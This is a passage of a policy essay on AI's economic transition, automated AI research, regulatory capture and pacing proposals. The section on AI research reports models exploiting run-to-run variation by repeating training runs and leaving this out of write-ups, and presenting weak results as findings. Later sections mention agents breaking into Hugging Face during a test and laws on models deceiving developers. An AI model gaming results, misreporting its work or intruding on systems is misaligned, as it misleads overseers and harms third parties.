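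A small number of firms supply the most capable models and the chips that run them. This is the weakest of the five differences, because Gasunie and EDF were more dominant in their markets than any AI company is. But the Dutch and French states owned all or part of those companies. Most governments today would have to steer foreign firms, since 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Norway also had to deal with foreign carmakers, and influenced the market by changing what its own citizens paid.

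The last difference is that AI helps to build AI. Some older technologies also did this to some extent. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers use computers to design computers. Others, such as gas pipelines, cannot help to design their successors. If AI systems could do most AI research, the speed of earlier transitions would be a poor guide to the speed of AI development.

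### Capability and cost

AI capability is improving faster than anything in the energy cases, and the price of using it is falling even faster. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. Bogaart and colleagues note that the later score was above the trend for earlier models.

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, about 750 times less, which is a much faster fall than the average. Earlier estimates also varied widely with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls of about 3-fold on one mathematics test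 and 24-fold on another, and a range of 10 to 1,000-fold across several levels of performance, so the average is a rough guide to any particular use. These are also prices for last year's performance, and companies that want the best current model still pay a lot.

High test scores do not mean that a model can do a job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. In November, Epoch tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

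### Chips, power and debt

The infrastructure is growing more slowly than prices are falling, but still very fast for heavy equipment. The computing power that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. Better chip designs also get more work out of the same computing power. According to Epoch AI, the capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year.

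Electricity supply is harder to expand at that rate. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* puts the largest AI data centre in September 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers. That is about the output of one of the reactors France built in the 1970s. Smil's argument that size slows energy transitions applies here, because data centres need power stations and cables as well as chips.

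Companies increasingly borrow to build AI infrastructure. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank said share prices depended on AI delivering the expected profits. This is close to the first of Herrera's misalignments. If the profits come late, building could slow sharply for reasons unrelated to the technology or any government's policy.

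### Use and economic effect

People have taken up AI quickly on their own. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use has more than doubled. Starting costs them little because they can use a chatbot on a phone or computer they already own.

Companies have been slower. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that the share of companies with at least ten employees using any AI technology rose from 8% in 2023 to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. In 2025, more than half of large companies reported using AI, but only about one in six small ones did. If all companies eventually adopt AI, growth at the 2023–2025 rate implies a diffusion time of about eight years, the middle case in the earlier example of a law that takes four years. But the share hardly changed between 2021 and 2023, and counting from 2021 roughly doubles the estimate. A firm with one translation tool also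 counts the same as a firm that has reorganised its work around AI, so these figures measure adoption and are weak evidence of transition.

So far, the clearest economic effect of AI comes from building it rather than using it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026) estimated that data-centre construction had raised US GDP by about 0.3%. Most of the money goes on imports, which add nothing to American output. Including the accompanying stock market boom, the gain is about 0.6%. Furman describes the signs of higher productivity as "debatable and not large". Statistics could be missing some benefits, and productivity figures take time to show a change. Even so, AI's price falls 13-fold a year and national output has barely moved, as sceptics of a fast transition would expect.

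### The case that diffusion sets the pace

The best-known sceptics are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI is a normal technology today, will remain one for the foreseeable future and should be treated as one. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so the label does not mean that AI is unimportant. They reject the idea of AI as a separate species that will soon escape human control.

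Their prediction depends on separating the stages of technological change. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss scholarship, explains these stages with a legal example. A company that trains a new language model has made an invention, and a company that uses the model to build a better legal research tool has made an innovation. Diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool widely. Companies can speed up the first stage a great deal without speeding up the last, because law firms still have to check the results, retrain staff and decide who is liable for mistakes.

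Electricity is the main precedent. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor and leaving everything else in place. They gained much more from rearranging the whole factory floor, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this took nearly 40 years from Edison's first central power station. They expect change to be slowest where errors are dangerous. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the paper, Narayanan adds that testing a model cannot show whether products built on it are useful.

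This argument fits the European company figures and the evidence from energy, where people replaced single appliances quickly and whole systems slowly. Its weakness is that it is hard to refute. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls it a worldview and warns readers not to adopt it just because one model, GPT-5, disappointed them. By the same reasoning, a very good model cannot count against it. Rapid, deep adoption in a regulated field such as medicine would be fairer evidence against it.

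Critics reply that AI, unlike earlier technologies, can help with its own adoption. An AI agent can rewrite old software, draft new procedures and train staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. *AI is not normal technology* argues that the essay it criticizes is popular mainly because people, including the critic, would like it to be true, which may be so but doesn't count against the thesis. The more serious challenge concerns the invention stage, where AI companies are both the makers and the first users of AI and can change how they work without waiting for hospitals or courts.

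### Could AI research speed itself up?

If AI systems did all the research on AI software while the number of chips stayed fixed, each doubling of software efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But the easy discoveries come first, so each further improvement takes more research. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each doubling comes sooner than the last, and slows down if r is below 1. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that the evidence suggests the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The calculation assumes full automation and no shortage of chips for experiments, and both assumptions are disputed.

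Frontier developers say they are partway to automating AI research. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) that most people he meets at frontier labs now code entirely through AI systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI met its goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026. The system carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI wants a full automated researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reports that Anthropic says humans make less than 10% of its decisions about research direction, but that no AI system can yet design its successor without help. These companies know the most about how far automation has gone, but they also sell AI and need investors to believe in it.

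Outside researchers tested the claim in three ways in 2026. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) measured how well models choose experiments, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) summarised an Epoch AI test in which models had to invent a training method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers.

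| Test | What the AI had | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Eight tasks with a clear score; 40 hours on one chip | Best human attempt on each task, from 24 experts | Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time |
| Owen and Bye | 3,000 chip-hours; no internet | A recent human method the models had not seen | GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human gain; Claude Fable 5 failed to improve on the baseline |
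| Kirgis and colleagues | Six days, $3,000 for model use, open web | The papers' original authors as reviewers | Both papers rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 |

The differences between the tasks explain much of the disagreement. Claude Opus 4.8, the main model in the two-paper study, came fairly close to the best experts in TasteVal, with 0.84 times their efficiency. It did well when it had a score to show whether an experiment had worked. In the open-ended study it had to decide what counted as an answer, and it settled for small, hand-made datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents did all the engineering, but they gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half their model-use budget unspent. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of their tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about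 half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

TasteVal also contains the strongest evidence of acceleration. Efficiency in choosing experiments doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and every three months since. But the quality of the final results, measured without regard to computing time, has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. The acceleration is therefore in how quickly models reach a good answer, which matters to companies that are short of chips.

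When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month figure into an existing forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe this as a naive extrapolation. Unlike frontier research, their tasks use one chip and give quick, clean feedback.

None of the 540 classified model submissions contained a truly new component, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran agents in a contest to train a small language model in fewer steps. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but none of the agents found a fundamentally new method. Tests that last a few days and have a fixed score seem to reward skilled recombination of existing ideas, whether by people or AI.

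A more specific weakness is that AI models handle random variation carelessly. The best human experts in TasteVal first measured how much results varied from run to run, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely checked this variation. In Epoch's test, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol exploited it by repeating almost identical training runs until one looked better, and their write-ups either left this out or barely mentioned it. People therefore have to check the results, which uses some of the time automation was supposed to save.

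Two things limit what we can conclude from the failures. First, Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers, who had already answered the question their own way, knew that an AI had written them. Second, a model that cannot do research alone may still speed up the people who can. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that combining the strengths of people and AI is the better approach for now, because researchers wait less time for results. Tests of fully autonomous research would not measure that gain.

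The tests also become outdated quickly. Owen and Bye call progress "exceptionally fast" even though they conclude that AI is far from automating its own research. Newer models did better on Owen and Bye's task, but they had probably seen the human method during training, so their results no longer measured invention. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the independent evaluator METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

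The evidence so far suggests that the invention stage is getting faster, but it does not yet show that research can run without people. Even fully automated research would not by itself remove the limits on adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe in hospitals, courts and small firms. It would mostly widen the gap between what AI can do and how much people use it. Governments would then have years to deal with adoption in most sectors, but perhaps only months to respond to a new capability.

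Governments may also learn of an acceleration late. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes a workshop where experts disagreed about how likely a runaway acceleration is. But they called automated AI research a possible source of major strategic surprise, partly because companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them. Surveys of company adoption would give no warning of such a change.

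## Who could capture AI policy, and is it happening?

OpenAI and Anthropic are newcomers that threaten how translation agencies and law firms work, but they are the established power among companies that train AI models. At least four groups have a position to defend in AI policy, and they want different things.

### Four kinds of incumbent

Frontier developers care most about rules on training and releasing models. Each would like the law to require what it already does, and a company with large legal and safety teams can handle paperwork that would overwhelm a ten-person company. According to CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, the supply chain and economics of AI already favour established technology companies, which have the means and motive to use their market power.

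Cloud and chip companies earn money from computing power no matter who trains the best model. They would want quick permits for data centres, freedom to export and no cap on computing power. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry, points out that a cap would directly cut demand for chips, while limits based on what a model can do would not. Google and Microsoft both rent out computing power and develop models.

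Venture capital firms own stakes in many small AI companies and want exemptions for them. Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest, argues in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* that many proposed exemptions fail to protect the companies they are meant for.

Professions that AI may displace are incumbents too, and they would want the law to reserve work for licensed people. In August 2025 Illinois banned therapy by AI, with support from the state's association of social workers. The ban protects patients from untested chatbots, but it also protects therapists from cheap competition, and it is unclear from the text which aim mattered more.

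### Lobbying and election spending

OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures reported in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much as in earlier years. According to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

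These sums are so small for such companies that they could multiply their lobbying budgets and hardly notice the cost. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent more than a thousand times as much on computing and infrastructure as all three companies together spent on lobbying.

Much more money went into the November 2026 midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. By late September, AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

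The money went to two opposing networks, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its main donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic is a major backer of the rival network, Public First, which favours stricter safeguards. An advocate of regulation told POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation, which overlooks Public First.

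The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him in a Democratic primary for Congress, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

In the general election, the most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted $250 million from cryptocurrency and AI super PACs combined, and found that most of the money spent in competitive races supported losing candidates. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

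Election results may understate the effect of this spending, because it also serves as a warning to other lawmakers. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim as blocking state rules and punishing lawmakers who push for them. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores may decide not to write the next bill. Some of the spending is also hard to trace. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules.

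### Attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years, although Congress had no national law to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Parekh notes that both Republican and Democratic states kept legislating.

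Companies have been more successful at softening state laws than at blocking them. California's governor vetoed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024 after much of the industry opposed it. Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 with Anthropic's support and mainly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. New York's governor had the maximum fine for a first violation of the RAISE Act cut from $10 million to $1 million. This is evidence of influence, but it doesn't prove capture, because some academics and Democratic members of Congress also opposed SB 1047.

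### Europe's code and timetable

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that shows developers of general-purpose models how to comply. About a thousand people and organisations could comment, but the companies that develop the models also had their own workshops with the drafters. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that civil society had far less access. The finished code came out in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, but Meta refused.

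Industry got more of what it wanted on timing. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the EU AI Act's main obligations. Most of them use AI or supply its makers, and few train frontier models. The European Commission refused, but in November 2025 it proposed to postpone the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to a delay.

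The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need to comply with the rules were not ready. That was true, although companies sit on the committees that write the standards. Whatever the motive, the delay is a problem because many more companies will have built high-risk systems into their work before the rules apply.

### Industry people in government

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's chief adviser on AI and cryptocurrency from early 2025 and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council. In November 2025 The New York Times reported that he still held hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI. Sacks disputed the article's claims about conflicts of interest. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, previously worked at Andreessen Horowitz. In March 2026 Trump appointed Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen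 Huang of Nvidia and Marc Andreessen to the council, which advises but does not make rules.

Governments have good reason to hire from the AI industry because few other people understand the technology well. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, made Jade Leung, who used to work at OpenAI, its chief technology officer. Staff who have left a company are also less of a worry than advisers who still own part of one.

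### When a company asks for rules on itself

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive outlined a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next one. The government could also block a training run. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture".

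His argument is about fixed costs. He says big labs can absorb them, especially if they sell a single family of models (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). A firm that makes many small custom models would have to pay them repeatedly. In August, Sacks compared a regulator to the offices that issue American driving licences (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). He predicted long queues for approval and a handicap against China. He would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for harm after it happens (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

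Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leaders and help smaller rivals. In an August 2026 post, archived by the newsletter The Code, he points out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue and that Anthropic wants pacing to apply only to the very best models. Parekh adds that Amodei wants federal law to set minimum standards that states may exceed, and does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

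Much of this dispute is about where to set the threshold for regulation. In October Sacks attacked a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for covering any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his objection that this threshold would eventually cover start-ups. He has a point, because GPT-4 passed it in 2023 and computing gets cheaper every year. A revenue threshold, which Andreessen Horowitz favours and SB 53 already uses, would address much of the objection, but it would exempt a well-funded new company with no sales, even if its model were dangerous.

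Who gains from a waiting period depends on how the law applies it. If only the company with the best model has to wait, its rivals catch up. If every company has to wait when it reaches the same level of capability, the leader keeps its lead at no extra risk. Amodei's August post describes a rule closer to the first design. In November he preferred blocking any model that reaches a capability threshold without matching safeguards, which is closer to the second design and would favour companies with large safety teams.

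Anthropic's own conduct is mixed evidence. It has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and adopted its own waiting period, but one of only 14 days. Parekh also reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors expected the plan to hurt the company.

Not everyone who distrusts Amodei agrees with Sacks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants regulation but objects to letting the leading company set the pace while it prepares to sell shares. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, takes a similar position. Kahn adds that more than 3,000 restaurants compete in San Francisco even though they have to follow many safety rules.

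The four tests for capture apply to the plan and to two alternatives: the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026, and the attempt to override state laws without a national law.

| | White House accord | Amodei's plan | Overriding state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who leads?** | The White House and the companies | Anthropic wrote the outline; Congress would decide | The White House, with support from AI investors |
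| **Whose options get money?** | None; companies police themselves | Testers and evaluators would gain work | None directly; companies save compliance costs |
| **What does the old system lose?** | Nothing enforceable | Developers' freedom to train and release without permission | Nothing; states lose power |
| **Can outsiders force a review?** | No | Yes, through evaluators, courts and states | Less easily than before |

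On these tests, overriding state laws looks most like capture, and the White House accord comes next. Amodei's plan does badly on who leads but well on the most important test, what the incumbents would lose. A company can profit from a rule that still changes the system, as Philips did when it called for an end to incandescent bulbs. However, Amodei's plan is only an outline, and Congress has passed nothing. Officials would still have to choose the testers, and few people outside the frontier companies have the skills to do the testing. The Dutch economics ministry faced a similar choice when it let industry chair its platforms.

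OpenAI's position is harder to classify. Brockman, a major donor to the network that wants light regulation, joined Altman in a 30 November essay calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Parekh notes that the essay proposes no government role, waiting period or enforcement. Without enforcement, such limits are compatible with the light regulation that Brockman's donations support.

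### Employees, courts and voters

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The demand therefore does not come only from executives, and many signatories probably own shares that could lose value in a slowdown. But the letter's aim is close to Anthropic's, so it is a better counterweight to companies that want no rules than to Anthropic.

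Lawsuits do not depend on any company's support. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida did in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. California sued in November over a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The state claims that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported.

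On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen went further and sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block continued development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own leaders on the dangers. Courts can hear such cases without a new law, but judgments may take years, and judges may hesitate to use a consumer law to halt a whole field of research.

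Public opinion has been the strongest force against the industry so far. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, and in November voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits voters' anger over data centres with helping Democrats win Congress. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers and White House officials increasingly see AI leaders as a political liability.

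But people oppose data centres mainly because they worry about the environment and their own quality of life. Their votes threaten cloud companies more directly than frontier developers, and a politician could satisfy them by moving a data centre, without regulating any AI model. Still, voters know about AI, whereas few people outside the ministries knew about the Dutch transition programme.

### What would count as evidence against capture

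The best evidence against capture would be a law that imposes more on its corporate supporters than they offered to accept. If Congress lengthened the waiting period, raised the fines or gave outside groups a right to challenge the regulator's decisions, and Anthropic still supported the bill, the charge of capture would be much weaker. It would be weaker still if the regulator delayed a model from a company that had lobbied to create the regulator, or if a new company reached the frontier after the rules took effect.

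Other changes would support the charge of capture. Congress might add a shield against lawsuits, override stricter state laws, or keep a fixed computing threshold as more small companies cross it. Lawmakers might also shorten the 60-to-90-day waiting period to the 14 days that Anthropic already observes.

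## Which ways of steering AI still work on a short timetable?

Even a law that avoids regulatory capture is of little use if it takes effect after the change it was meant to shape. Governments probably have years to regulate how most sectors adopt AI, but perhaps only months to respond to a new capability. Each of the main ways of steering AI has a rough counterpart in an earlier transition.

| Instrument for AI | Historical counterpart | How long the counterpart took |
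|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes and other experiments | Dutch energy transition platforms | Six years to choose their paths |
| Control of chips, building sites and power | Dutch natural gas monopoly | Twelve years from the discovery to half of all energy |
| Disclosure and incident reports | The hygienists' counts of deaths in Dutch towns | Some forty years until The Hague built its sewers |
| Pacing | Britain's 1865 speed limit for road vehicles | Quick to impose, but Parliament kept it for 31 years |
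| Bans | The end of ordinary light bulbs in the EU | Six years from Philips's proposal to the last step |
| Support for people who lose work | The Limburg mine closures | Nine years from the first announcement to the last mine |
| Publicly owned computing | German town waterworks | About twenty years to go from under a third of larger towns to almost 90% |

These times are only a rough guide, because the Dutch had to lay pipes and the Germans had to dig, while a reporting rule needs little more than a form and an office to collect it.

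### Experiments and sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try out a product on real customers for a limited time while a regulator watches, often with some rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator opened an early one in 2016. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required every member state to set up at least one for AI by August 2026. Sandboxes share a weakness with the Dutch transition experiments, in that officials learn only about products whose makers apply, and nothing in the existing system has to change.

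Sandboxes suit AI adoption better than frontier development. A hospital that tries a diagnostic tool on its own patients for six months can find errors that the developer's tests missed, and those findings will still be useful a year later. A frontier model may be out of date by the end of such a trial. A trial also needs an end date, after which a regulator must decide whether to change the rules. Nobody in the Dutch programme had to make that decision.

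### Chips, building sites and power

Governments that succeeded in changing their energy systems controlled networks or prices. The nearest equivalents for AI are chips, data centres and power connections. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that frontier AI needs huge amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments significant leverage. Only a few companies can make the best chips, and they depend on machines from ASML in the Netherlands.

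Estimates of how much a limit on computing power would slow AI come from models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives, from the steady past growth of both computing power and the length of tasks AI can complete, that halving the growth of computing power would also halve the growth in task length. The derivation assumes that AI cannot speed up its own improvement through software alone, which the paper calls contestable. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that a company whose AI agents already do research would progress about six times more slowly with a tenth of the computing power for research and development, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8 times.

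The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022, though it has since loosened some of the limits. At home it is trying to build data centres faster, and TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) reports that the president backs more of them. Local voters have been the main obstacle, but when a county refuses a data centre, the developer usually builds it in another county. Permits would give governments more influence over AI if they came with conditions, such as reporting large training runs or letting inspectors see what the chips are doing.

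Officials can at least see large projects coming. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that the time between starting a project and using the result grows with the project's scale. Officials have less leverage behind the frontier, though, because prices fall so fast that many companies may soon be able to afford a capability that only the largest can afford now.

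### Disclosure and incident reports

Governments have put disclosure rules into law faster than any other instrument. A Californian legislator proposed SB 53, a disclosure bill, on 7 January 2025, and it became law on 29 September, according to *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. It took effect on 1 January 2026, less than a year after it was proposed. The EU proposed its rules for high-risk uses of AI in April 2021, and they will take effect in December 2027, more than six years later.

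| Law | Enacted | Main dates | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Final version in March 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027; yearly independent audits from 2028 | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | Bans since February 2025; general-purpose models since August 2025; high-risk uses from December 2027 | "Without undue delay", for the most capable models |

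The EU has given AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, until August 2028 to comply. California and New York have similar AI laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, both put their strictest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took over 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

A late version of the Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a critical incident narrowly. The definition covers deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, harm from a "catastrophic risk" (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage), and models that deceive their developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July without causing harm on that scale, so OpenAI would probably have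 had to report the break-in only if the agents had also deceived it. Developers also set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

Other parts of the Illinois bill are better suited to fast change. Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, including those not yet on sale. From 2028, an outside auditor must also check their compliance. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the later date gives developers time to prepare, but the delay also means that no auditor has to examine the models of 2026 or 2027.

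Reports change little unless somebody has to act on them. Dutch councils did little for two decades after the hygienists' figures showed which districts were deadly. New York has gone furthest towards solving this problem. Its law gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the office can tighten duties without waiting for the legislature. In California, the Department of Technology will review the definitions in that state's law every year, as Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes, but only the legislature can change them.

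Congress may replace these state laws before they have had much effect. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state laws for three years. A power to block models would be stronger than anything the states have. But if Congress removed the state duties before a federal agency was ready to take over, nobody would be enforcing such duties in the meantime.

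The White House accord shows how quickly companies can agree when the agreement isn't legally binding. Six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team that tests them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord therefore calls for outside audits before Illinois starts requiring them in 2028. But Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it refers only vaguely to future laws. Nobody outside the companies can penalise a company for skipping one of the checks.

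### Pacing

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when companies in a jurisdiction develop AI above a specified capability. Until recently, slowing a technology down was an unpopular idea. In *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 2*, an article for actuaries, Margan thought it was becoming nearly impossible, so regulators would have to change how they make rules instead. By late 2026, the head of a leading AI company was asking for a slowdown.

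Amodei's proposal would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a model to develop its successor. The wait would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. The company could still sell the model during the wait.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, models the effect of a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027. The wait delays the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The second delay is probably longer because each late model also delays the next. Lifland generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, and calls the estimates highly uncertain.

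In Lifland's model, Anthropic's own measures cause much shorter delays. If the company's 14-day wait applied throughout, the delays would be about two and four weeks. Its postponement of pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in fog near the Grand Canyon and wants it to stop. He supposes that six more generations of models would follow once AI begins improving itself quickly, so a 14-day wait for each would add up to twelve weeks. Lifland is less dismissive of short waits, because a company that tries one learns how to run a longer one.

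Limits on computing power for research could slow AI more than a waiting period. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on the computing power a company uses for research and development, a rising tax below the cap, and a limit on single training runs as a backstop. Lifland also prefers caps on research computing to blocking models that cross a capability threshold. To enforce the caps, inspectors would have to distinguish research from serving customers, since the same chips can do both.

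A limit on AI can also lead to a burst of progress when it ends, because companies may go on buying chips and collecting ideas while it holds them back. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that this happens only if the policy either ends suddenly or is evaded by companies, and if progress can largely catch up to where it would have been without the policy. Governments can reduce the risk of a sudden end by loosening the limit in steps.

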